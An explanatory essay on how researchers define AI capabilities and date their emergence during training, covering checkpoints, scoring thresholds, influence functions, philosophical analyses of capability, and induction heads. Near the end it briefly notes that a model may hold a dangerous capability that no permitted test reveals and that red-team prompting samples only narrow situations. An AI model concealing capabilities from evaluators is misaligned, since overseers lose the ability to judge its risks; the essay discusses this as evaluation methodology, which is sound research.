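# Defining AI capabilities precisely enough to study how they arise during training

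## What a capability claim says and how one is traced to training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Its output for a given text depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. A training procedure sets these weights, so the abilities people later find in the finished model, such as arithmetic or planning, develop during training rather than being written in by hand. Researchers want to know at what point in training these abilities develop, and how.

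Researchers usually use "capability" to mean something a model can do reliably under some suitable conditions, as distinct from what it does on one occasion. Philosophers have long disagreed about what "can" means in sentences like that. The definition leaves so much open that two careful researchers can study the same model and disagree about when an ability arose, or what caused it, even though they call it by the same name.

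### How developers make a language model

Training begins with random weights. In pretraining, a program feeds the network a batch of text and computes a loss, which is high when the network gave low probability to the tokens that followed. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves to the next batch. For each model in Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, the program repeated this 143,000 times, with about two million tokens in each batch. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but has had little training in following instructions.

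*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents. Post-training, which gives the model practice in answering, had three stages. The team first had the model imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it on pairs of answers to favour the better one (direct preference optimisation). Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

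Pretraining and post-training are not cleanly separated. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining data to prepare the model for later training. A skill in the base model may therefore come partly from the kind of material people associate with post-training, so showing that the base model already had a skill doesn't show that the skill came from predicting ordinary web text.

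Developers can record how a model changes during training by saving copies of its weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can test it like any other model. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per run: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps after that. Runs also differ by seed, the random starting point. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and changed only the seeds that determine the initial weights and the make-up of the batches.

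Such releases are getting larger and more frequent. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, meant for people with modest computing budgets who want to study how models learn. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (September 2026) reports that the institute IFM published a family of models with up to 375 billion weights, together with its data and intermediate checkpoints. Reuters also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the data behind their models. Both companies keep the weights of their leading models private as well. Outsiders therefore learn where capabilities come from mostly by studying models other than the ones they most want to explain.

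### What "the model can do X" leaves open

Someone who claims that a model can do X still has to specify which model, which tasks, what background conditions, what counts as success, and how much success is enough.

A capability claim needs to specify a training checkpoint as well as a model, since "Pythia-70M" names a long series of checkpoints. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested Pythia models for the ability to continue a pattern that had already occurred in the text. The 70-million-weight model acquired this ability early and later lost part of it. A score for the attention pattern behind the ability fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

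A capability claim also depends on which tasks are used to test it. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the training of several open models. All the models learned early to put a word into capitals. Scores on tasks that combined spelling a word backwards with some other operation mostly stayed at zero throughout the first trillion tokens, where the study ended. A researcher asking when models learn to "manipulate strings" could therefore use these data to support either "early" or "not yet", depending on the task chosen.

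Background conditions are everything in a test apart from the model and the task, including the prompt, the sampling method and any tools. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that small changes in wording and format can change a score considerably, and that some models give an explanation when they are supposed to choose between options. Background conditions can also distort causal claims. Ettinger and colleagues point to work in which fixing the prompt template improved results more than reinforcement learning did. An experimenter who compared a badly prompted base model with a well-prompted trained one would wrongly attribute the template's effect to the reward.

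What counts as success matters because some scoring rules are all-or-nothing. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so accuracy can leap while the probability of the right answer climbs smoothly. Critics have argued on this ground that reported leaps in ability are artefacts of the scoring. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, conclude that the criticism explains some cases and fails for others, because abrupt changes also turn up in continuous measures and in the networks' internals. Shah and colleagues draw a more general moral from comparisons between models and people: a result belongs to a model together with an assumption linking its outputs to the ability in question, and a strong result under one assumption may vanish under another. (Whether a test captures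 the ability it is named after is what psychologists call construct validity.)

The choice of threshold causes the most trouble because it looks like a technicality. *How2Everything* (2026) scored checkpoints of one model, OLMo 2 7B, on a benchmark of how-to procedures. The score was 0.09 near the start, 4.74 at step 93,000, 7.10 at step 187,000, 10.43 at the end of pretraining and 22.29 after midtraining. If the threshold is 5, the model gains the ability within the first fifth or so of pretraining, but if it is 20, the model gains it during midtraining.

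The choice of threshold can also change a finding about models in general. Liu and colleagues define a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which performance passes a threshold. When they fixed the threshold in advance, for instance at 80% accuracy, tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of .81 across 45 pairs (1 would mean identical orders). When they set it at a fraction of each model's own best score, the agreement dropped substantially. They explain that a model whose best accuracy is 10% reaches nine-tenths of its best at 9%, and so counts as having learned a task it still fails 91% of the time. This is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but the main result, a common order of learning across models, holds under only one of the two definitions they tried.

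Howe had a similar problem. The original rule dated copying to the point where a run reached half of its own maximum score, but a single outlier late in one run distorted the maximum and therefore the date. Fixed criteria need checking too, though this takes little work. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tested whether a change in a network's internal geometry comes before the matching skill, and repeated the analysis with accuracy thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. For hard tasks, the internal change came first every time. For some easy tasks, lowering the threshold moved the skill's date ahead of the internal change.

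### Four questions about origin

"How did the capability arise?" is ambiguous in its own right. It can ask:

- when in training the capability appeared;
- which data or rewards produced it;
- what change inside the network produced it;
- why this run acquired it, at this point, when another did not.

Howe's experiments on very small networks bear on all of these questions. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. The ability to copy repeated patterns appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400. Ten more networks, trained on the same language with the repetition removed, never learned to copy, so the repetition in the data was necessary. A component that attends to the previous token formed a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, and the runs in which it formed sooner were almost always the runs that copied sooner (a rank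 correlation of 0.977). This only partly explains why some runs copied sooner than others, because it doesn't explain why the component formed sooner in those runs.

Researchers find out when a capability arises by testing a series of checkpoints, so the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely they can date it. Liu and colleagues sampled a checkpoint about every 20 billion tokens. They could show that copying comes first among their tasks, but Howe found that it appears in Pythia at around 2 billion tokens, well within their first interval. The method extends to post-training when developers release a checkpoint after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three base models through post-training. One is OLMo 3 7B, from which Ai2 built a reasoning model, a conversational model and a model that skipped the imitation stage and went straight to reinforcement learning. Comparing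 these three branches narrows down the stage at which a change occurred, but it doesn't identify the cause, because anything that happened between two checkpoints could be responsible.

To find the internal change, researchers look for a progress measure, a quantity computed from the network's internals that grows as a mechanism forms. The best-known case is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers used such measures to find that the general solution grew steadily through the long period when test performance looked flat. There are then two defensible answers to when the capability appeared, one for the mechanism and one for the behaviour. To show that the mechanism matters, researchers have to interfere with its formation. In a type of language model that fills in missing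 words, they suppressed an attention pattern that tracks grammatical structure, and the grammatical ability that normally follows it came later.

Studying why training runs differ requires repeating them with different seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues did this with fifty runs and found training largely consistent. Only two runs stood out in final accuracy, and both had loss spikes during training. But agreement between seeds on individual answers settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so two runs with the same average accuracy can get different questions right. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports larger differences on some tasks, which some seeds solve and others of the same model size fail outright. Most public releases have one run per model size, so an account of how a capability arose in such a model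 may apply only to that run.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. The simplest method is to search the training text for exact matches to parts of the model's output. This works for memorised facts, but Barez and colleagues observe that it explains little about a translation or a piece of reasoning, because the matching fragments don't show how the model combined them.

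The influence function asks a counterfactual question instead: what would have changed if this example had counted for slightly more? Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. The best weights shift, and at ε = 0 the rate of the shift is

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here ∇L(z, θ*) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse lets the weights move far where the loss is flat and hardly at all where it is steep. To get from weights to behaviour, choose a quantity M, such as the loss on a test question, and apply the chain rule:

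I(z) = −∇M(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This is the influence of z on M. If M is a loss, a negative value means that giving z more weight in training would have improved the model's answer. Deleting z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the formula predicts that deletion changes M by about −I(z)/n.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that H has an inverse, but in large networks the weights are rarely at a minimum, and H is usually impossible to invert or numerically unstable. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula does poorly in practice. The standard fix replaces H with a matrix that can be inverted stably. The formula then estimates how the weights respond to z when both the weights and the model's predictions are kept close to what they were after training. Experiments confirm that the estimates match this new target, but that doesn't show they match the result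 of training the model without z.

An influence score is a prediction about how a model would behave if it were trained on different data. Every input to the formula comes from the existing model, so the only way to test the prediction is to change the data, retrain and check the result.

Even then, it matters which retraining one has in mind. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that examples seen late in training have more influence than examples seen early. So estimating an example's average effect when the data is reshuffled and the model retrained is different from holding the actual run fixed and estimating the example's effect on that particular model. They say researchers commonly confuse the two. The datamodels method is of the first kind. It trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a regression that predicts a model's behavior from the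 examples in its subset. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) stays much closer to one actual run. Its experiment restarts OLMo 2 1B from the public checkpoint at step 1,907,359, follows Ai2's published midtraining settings, and replaces selected chunks of text while keeping every other chunk in its place in the sequence. The altered model and a control then go through post-training with the same settings.

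Experiments on a whole pretraining run are rare because training is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32-billion-weight model took 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million. Barez and colleagues single out one such experiment, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion weights on differently filtered data and removed knowledge that stood in for dangerous biology. Removing data also changes the effect of the data that stays. In one study, deleting some personal information from the training set could make a model memorise more of the personal information left in it. The contribution of an example therefore depends on the rest of the training data.

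### Studying the process and studying the result

Most research on language models examines them after training. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI has to study training dynamics, the process by which a model's behaviour came about. They criticise the habit of patching unwanted behaviour in post-training without asking why it developed. They say a proper theory should make predictions before the experiment, as researchers do when they use scaling laws to forecast a model's pretraining loss from its size and computing budget. It should treat a model as a snapshot of something that changes over time. It should also be explicit about what it leaves out. For example, averaging over random seeds treats the differences between them as noise. They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict the outcome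 of training, then redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design a training procedure that produces the properties they want.

They add that these powers are signs of understanding but can't replace it, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything. Howe's forecasts are an example. Howe fixed a rule in advance, that copying arrives about 975 steps after its precursor, and then tested it on new runs in two new settings. The forecast interval was right for all ten runs in one setting and nine of ten in the other. This is better than most of the field manages; Barez and colleagues note that nearly all claimed early-warning signs were found by looking back over completed runs. But the gap between the precursor and copying more than doubled when Howe halved either the learning rate or the batch size, so the rule had worked without capturing what determines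 the gap.

Biderman and colleagues accept that models keep improving without such a theory, but argue that this success is fragile because what works at one scale offers limited guidance at the next. Their argument is most convincing for loss and memorisation, where they can point to predictions that came true, whereas for capabilities they mainly propose a research programme.

Naomi Saphra argued in 2023, in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, that a structure in a finished network, like an organ in an animal, is easy to misread if one ignores how it developed. It may be left over from an earlier stage, or be a side effect that never had a function. A good example is the selective neuron, which responds to one category of output and looks like a natural unit of explanation. Biderman and colleagues report that such neurons turned out to damage performance, and that later work traced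 them to the early part of training. Saphra's own example concerns text classifiers that fell into clusters when her team trained them from different seeds. The final models couldn't show whether the clusters were different solutions or whether models in one were just slower to reach the other. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, although some others crossed over to the better cluster.

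She advises repeating any analysis of a finished model at several earlier checkpoints. She doesn't claim that this history is always needed, or that it is enough. Causal claims require interventions, and researchers can establish from the final weights alone that a neuron responds to some property or that a network contains a piece of information. People also use the finished model, not its earlier checkpoints, so if the question is whether it has a dangerous ability today, it doesn't matter when the ability appeared.

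Another reason to study finished models is that the historical method depends on them. Researchers developed the progress measures for grokking by first working out how a fully trained network did modular addition, then going back through the checkpoints to see that mechanism form. Until they understood the finished mechanism, they had no way of knowing what to look for in the earlier checkpoints.

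## When a model counts as having a capability

A test score records what a model did under one set of background conditions. A capability is supposed to be something the model has whether or not anyone is testing it, so inferring a capability from a score requires a rule. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed one in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition.

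They define a model as an architecture with its weights. They treat the tokeniser that cuts text into tokens, the sampling procedure, the prompt and any content filter as background conditions, though they regard this boundary as largely a convention. They also distinguish the test question from the prompt. For two-digit addition, the question is a pair of numbers such as 23 and 34, and a prompting strategy turns the pair into text such as "What is 23 + 34?".

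### Three requirements, and a simple analysis that fails

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so evidence that he has the ability has to come from success on many vases. They call this requirement reliability. To show why it applies to models too, they imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. This program might give any answer a language model gives, yet it can do almost nothing.

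Kevin might also fail despite having the ability, because the room is dark or something distracts him. An account of capabilities therefore has to separate competence (having the ability) from performance (displaying it), and explain how the ability can stay the same while the methods of drawing it out change. Worked examples in the prompt, a different sampling procedure or a different way of dividing up the text can raise a model's score without changing its weights.

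Finally, Kevin might get every vase right and still lack the ability. He may have seen them all before, with their labels, or he may be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Under the requirement of non-coincidence, the account shouldn't count such accidental successes as evidence of the ability, and it should provide a way to detect them.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that most practitioners use what philosophers call the orthodox analysis, on which a model can do X if and only if it reliably does X under some background conditions. This definition requires reliability and allows for failures under bad conditions, but it also counts success that is only coincidental. In language-inference tests, for example, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model,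 owed much of its high score to three shortcut rules. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. That rule fails on a pair like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", and BERT did worse on items the researchers wrote so that the shortcuts gave wrong answers. Memorised answers cause the same problem. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its success on that set was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

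The orthodox analysis can wrongly count a model that can only copy as able to add, because it allows a prompting strategy to be any function from questions to inputs. Such a function can compute the sum and put the answer in the prompt: "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model then gets every sum right by copying the answer.

### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin's remedy comes from an old idea about human abilities, that someone can do a thing if she would do it if she tried. Their version for models runs as follows. Given a choice of operationalisation, model M is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which this conditional holds reliably across the test questions: *if the best explanation of M's output is that the output is directed at doing X, then M succeeds in doing X.*

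When the "if" part is true they say that the model "tries" to do X. This is shorthand, and doesn't imply that the model wants or intends anything. They offer a behavioural test for it. An output is directed at X when it meets two conditions:

- it changes when the experimenter changes the input in ways that are relevant to X;
- it stays the same when the experimenter changes the input in ways that are irrelevant to X.

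The output doesn't have to be right, so a model can try and fail.

Suppose a model receives "What is 23 + 34?" and outputs 57, which is evidence that it can add. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the output, and rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. If the prompt is instead "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", an output of 57 is not evidence that the model can add, because it will stay at 57 when 23 becomes 24. A better explanation is that the model is repeating the number in the instruction, which the experimenter can check by changing that number to 61 and seeing whether the output changes to match. An output of 57 is also not evidence of addition if the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before posing the sum and the model happens to pick 57, because the output is likely to change if the experimenter just writes "plus"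 for "+".

Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 alters the question but leaves the sum at 57, so a change is relevant to the test only if it alters the right answer. A model that multiplies whenever it sees a plus sign poses another problem. Its outputs change with the numbers but not with the wording, so the test, read literally, counts it as trying to add and failing. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin advise looking for changes where the rival explanations imply different behavior. The change to 24 + 33 is one of these, because the product goes from 782 to 792 while the sum stays the same.

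Their evaluation protocol puts the pieces together:

1. Fix an operationalisation and generate many test questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Put every question to the model and record the outputs.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions, it has the capability. If there is no such set, it doesn't.

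Step 4 can leave very little evidence to judge by. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a model that tries to do X on only a narrow range of questions. In step 5, a verdict that the model can't do X is always provisional, because it covers every set of conditions and the experimenter has tried only some of them.

The authors admit other limits. No behavioural test can separate two capabilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions, and some philosophers think that understanding language and tracking which words occur together are such a pair. In some tasks, no change to the input is irrelevant. In translation, for example, any change to the sentence may change which translations are correct. Behaviour also never settles which explanation is best, especially when we can't make the assumptions about a system that we make about people. In such cases,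 they say, researchers may have to examine the model's internal states and intervene on them.

The analysis also faces a counterexample. If developers trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. The same problem arises in philosophy for human abilities, and Harding and Sharadin point to an existing fix, which also requires that there be something the model could practically do that would amount to doing X. For a language model, they measure how available an action is by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it.

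### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. A native speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", and someone who gets lost in a sentence full of nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes how psychologists have used the distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropping may only show poor motor control. Researchers can also use the distinction to confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

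Firestone proposes three ways to compare people and machines fairly: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or give each a task suited to it. For example, image classifiers confidently label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, their choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict. But when Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a task that people find trivial, all nine stayed at or near chance. Firestone found no difference in testing conditions that could explain this, and concluded that the difference between people and these networks was probably a deep one.

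Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define a language model's performance as how closely its behaviour meets some standard of success, and its competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers apply this distinction to models almost entirely to discount successes as evidence of competence. They define anthropocentric bias as judging models by human standards without good reason.

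A model can fail a test and still have the competence being tested. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also compared the models' probabilities for the two sentences, and this often produced better results. Answering the question requires a model to report a judgement about grammar as well as be sensitive to grammar. Unequal preparation can also make models look worse than people. In an earlier study, people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

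Too little computation can also hide a capability. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. It was given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same weights, it ranked "jars" higher after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher after more.

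The other form of bias is to treat a model as incompetent because its method differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A model with a general procedure for adding would be competent even if no human adds that way, whereas one that looked up every sum in a huge memorised table would not, because it couldn't handle new cases.

### The case against crediting hidden competence

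This generosity is easily taken too far, because someone defending the claim that a model has a capability can always blame a failure on the prompt, just as a critic can always attribute a success to memorisation.

Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that we can't generalise from performance to competence in machines as we do in people. Someone who can do one intellectually demanding task can probably do many others, but we can't assume this of a machine that succeeds at one. The same caution applies to failures. We excuse Kevin's mistakes in a dark room partly because we know a great deal about people and eyesight, and we know much less about models.

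In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set out a more systematic objection, which they call the robustness strategy. The objection is that a model with a capability should succeed on every type of task for which that capability is enough. If the model fails on one type, the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes on the others, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

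They accept that this reasoning can be informative but think it is hard to apply. A model may miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which is closer to a problem of perception than of reasoning. Critics who attribute successes to memorisation have to say how different a new question must be from those in the training data for success on it to count as evidence of the capability. They also need to say how finely to define the capability, since people have plenty of quirks that nobody treats as part of reasoning or believing.

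Researchers may hold people to a lower standard than models. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that they are sceptical of the machine's score but seldom of the human score it is compared with. Buckner calls scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence "anthropofabulation". One remedy is to excuse some of the models' errors, as we do for people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) mentions another possibility, that people's competence is closer to their actual performance than linguists usually assume. In that case, we should count people's errors as well.

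Millière and Rathkopf excuse a model's failure as the effect of an auxiliary demand only if that demand lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. Experiments can establish the first condition but not the second. Lewis and Mitchell gave models letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, saw their scores drop, and inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools. If scores recover when a model has a counting tool, then counting was the obstacle, but whether counting is part of the ability being tested depends on what we mean by analogy.

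Evidence from inside a model can help establish whether it has a capability. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, rank evidence by whether it concerns behaviour, the information encoded in a model, or the causal role of that information. They consider causal evidence the strongest but say it is scarce. They also describe a result that is hard to classify. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. It may have had the competence but been hindered when the answer was improbable, or it may have learned partly to guess likely sentences. Anyone who claims hidden competence should at least show that removing the supposed obstacle restores success. Otherwise, the failures should count against the model.

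### Whether an early checkpoint already has the capability

Harding and Sharadin's analysis requires only that suitable conditions exist, so a checkpoint that fails under the standard prompt already has the capability if it would succeed reliably under a better one. An experimenter who tests every checkpoint with one fixed prompt, and has ruled out coincidences, may therefore date the capability too late but never too early. Part of the rise in a score may come from the model's growing ability to handle the prompt. When comparing models, Harding and Sharadin recommend testing each one under the conditions in which it does best, including prompts written for it. Since they identify a model by its weights, every checkpoint is a different model and would need its own search for those conditions, which is a lot of work for a run with 154 checkpoints.

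This test can date capabilities too early. The requirement of trying excludes prompts that contain the answer, but not prompts that contain the method. Suppose a checkpoint can follow written instructions, and a prompt explains step by step how to do a task the model has never met. Its outputs may then change when they should and otherwise stay the same, so it passes the test. By this standard, a model that follows instructions well enough has every capability that someone could explain in a prompt, and all of them would date from when it learned to follow instructions. A study of how capabilities arise needs to say beforehand which background conditions may vary, and to date the capability relative to those. Harding and Sharadin do something similar for deployed models by holding fixed whatever users can't change.

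Grokking, the delayed step from memorising examples to solving new ones, raises a different problem. Millière and Rathkopf point out that in the case of modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), the memorised answers went on holding down the test score after the general circuit had formed, until later training removed them. On their view the competence was there before the clean-up. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural protocol gives a later date if no change to the background conditions can get past the memorised answers, because removing those answers would change the weights and therefore the model. (They do allow success conditions that apply to a model's internal states, and with one of those the date could move earlier.)

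Some researchers reject the idea that one good set of conditions is enough. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. To measure fragility, one varies the force and records when the glass breaks. To measure a capability, one has to propose what makes the task hard, vary it, and record the probability of success, which they write as

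p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π the relevant features of the situation and θ the properties of the system. For arithmetic, π might include the number of digits and the number of steps. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly defines a capability as a latent property that predicts success from the difficulty of the task. On this approach each checkpoint has a curve, and training moves the curve towards harder problems. An experimenter can still pick a date, but only by choosing a level of difficulty and a success rate.

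Voudouris and colleagues also object that safety testers who hunt for a prompt that provokes bad behaviour sample a tiny, specially selected region of possible situations. They are criticising tests of what models tend to do, but the criticism applies equally to a capability that appears under only one contrived prompt. It is a good reason to report how wide a range of prompts elicits the capability, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the capability under other prompts. Indeed, they accept that a system may have a dangerous capability that no permissible test would reveal. Applying their theory also requires knowing which features make a task hard for a model, and they concede that for most tasks nobody knows this yet.

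### Training that elicits and training that adds

Instead of searching for a better prompt, an experimenter can test for a capability by training the model a little more. Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model because its weights are different, and they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one from its weights. But they treat the new model's success as indirect evidence about the old one if the extra training was slight compared with the original training. The limit on extra training matters for early checkpoints, since enough "light" training would eventually amount to the rest of pretraining.

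Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer, mostly changes how often a model tries to do something, not how often it succeeds when it tries. Suppose a model attempts 20% of the questions in a test and gets 90% of its attempts right, so its accuracy is 18%. If training raises its attempts to 95% with the same success rate, its accuracy rises to 85.5%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the training had added a capability. The comparison is fair only if the questions the model first attempted were no easier than the rest. Researchers who compare a base model with its reinforcement-trained successor face a related choice about whether to credit the base model when any of its many samples is right, as pass@k does.

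Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure the difference between eliciting and teaching in bits. They point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, and that accuracy can improve in both cases. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

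Here ℓ is the loss on training example i, with input xᵢ and answer yᵢ, just before the model learns from it. The sum is the number of bits needed to transmit all n answers using the model's predictions as it learns. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, so the second term is the number of bits needed to transmit n answers using the finished model. The difference is the amount of useful information the model has absorbed from the training examples.

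Suppose two models start at chance on yes-or-no questions, which means a loss of one bit per answer, and both train on 1,000 examples. The first stays at chance for 10 examples and is perfect from then on, so its EDL is 10 bits, while the second stays at chance for 600 before becoming perfect, so its EDL is 600 bits. Both have the same scores before and after training, but training supplied far more information to the second model.

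Donoway and colleagues use toy models to work out what each kind of training should look like. In elicitation, an example may only need to show the model which of its existing abilities to use. "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which is wanted. In their model of teaching, the task has many separate parts, and the information gained per example rises until the examples have covered nearly all the parts, then falls. Learning the answer format can obscure these patterns by producing a quick early gain that has little to do with the capability, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. They present the toy models as illustrations and leave the empirical test to a companion paper.

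EDL has the advantage of excluding pure memorisation, so its expected value is zero if the training answers are random. But it depends on the training algorithm, so a badly chosen learning rate can change the result. A small value also shows only that the training supplied little information, which could happen even if the skill was new but simple. One way to check is to give the same training to a much earlier checkpoint. If EDL is also small there, the skill may just be easy to learn. If it is much larger, something the model acquired between the two checkpoints explains the difference.

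## Copying a pattern from the context

If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, a language model will often predict B. Researchers call this kind of copying induction. It is a good capability to start with because the definition is narrow and easy to test, and researchers know roughly how models do it. An experimenter can use random tokens so that the model can't rely on memorised phrases. If the model is copying, changing B where it first appears should change the prediction, and changing unrelated tokens should not.

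### The mechanism

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers, each containing several attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, and brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. The weights for a given text are the head's attention pattern.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave the account of copying that later work builds on. Suppose "Dursleys" appears earlier in a model's context, as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and the model has now reached "urs" for the second time.

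1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has added to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "leys" therefore carries the information that "urs" came before.
2. An induction head in a later layer compares the current token, "urs", with these records. It puts most of its weight on the position where they match, which is the position of "leys".
3. The induction head raises the probability of the token at that position, so the model predicts "leys".

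The same mechanism causes mistakes. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". As models acquired induction heads, they got worse at predicting "Potter" there.

Researchers detect induction heads by giving the model s random tokens and then the same tokens again. A common measure is the prefix-matching score:

score = (1/(s − 1)) · Σᵢ A(s + i → i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1

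Here A(s + i → i + 1) is the weight that the head, at position s + i, puts on position i + 1. Position s + i holds the second copy of token i, and position i + 1 holds the token that followed the first copy. A score near 1 means the head nearly always attends to the token that comes next if the pattern repeats. Olsson and colleagues also require the head to make that token more likely.

This account implies that a one-layer model can't do induction, because the second head needs the output of the first. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models. They then altered the attention mechanism so that each position carried some information about the token before it. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement in prediction that normally comes with induction heads, and deeper models showed it earlier in training than usual.

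In ordinary models with two or more layers, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which left a visible bump in the loss curve. Howe's later experiments fit the same account, since the previous-token head formed first and the time it formed predicted when copying would appear.

### Fifty runs, many dates

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, dated copying in five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. Their main prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. A run has the capability if the right token y* is the model's most likely next token at the final checkpoint:

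argmax_y p(y | x) = y*

where x is the prompt. For each run that passed, they looked for the first checkpoint that met the same condition. They used binary search: test a checkpoint in the middle, move earlier if it succeeds and later if it fails, and repeat. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It works only if a run never loses the ability after gaining it, which they report was true of their runs.

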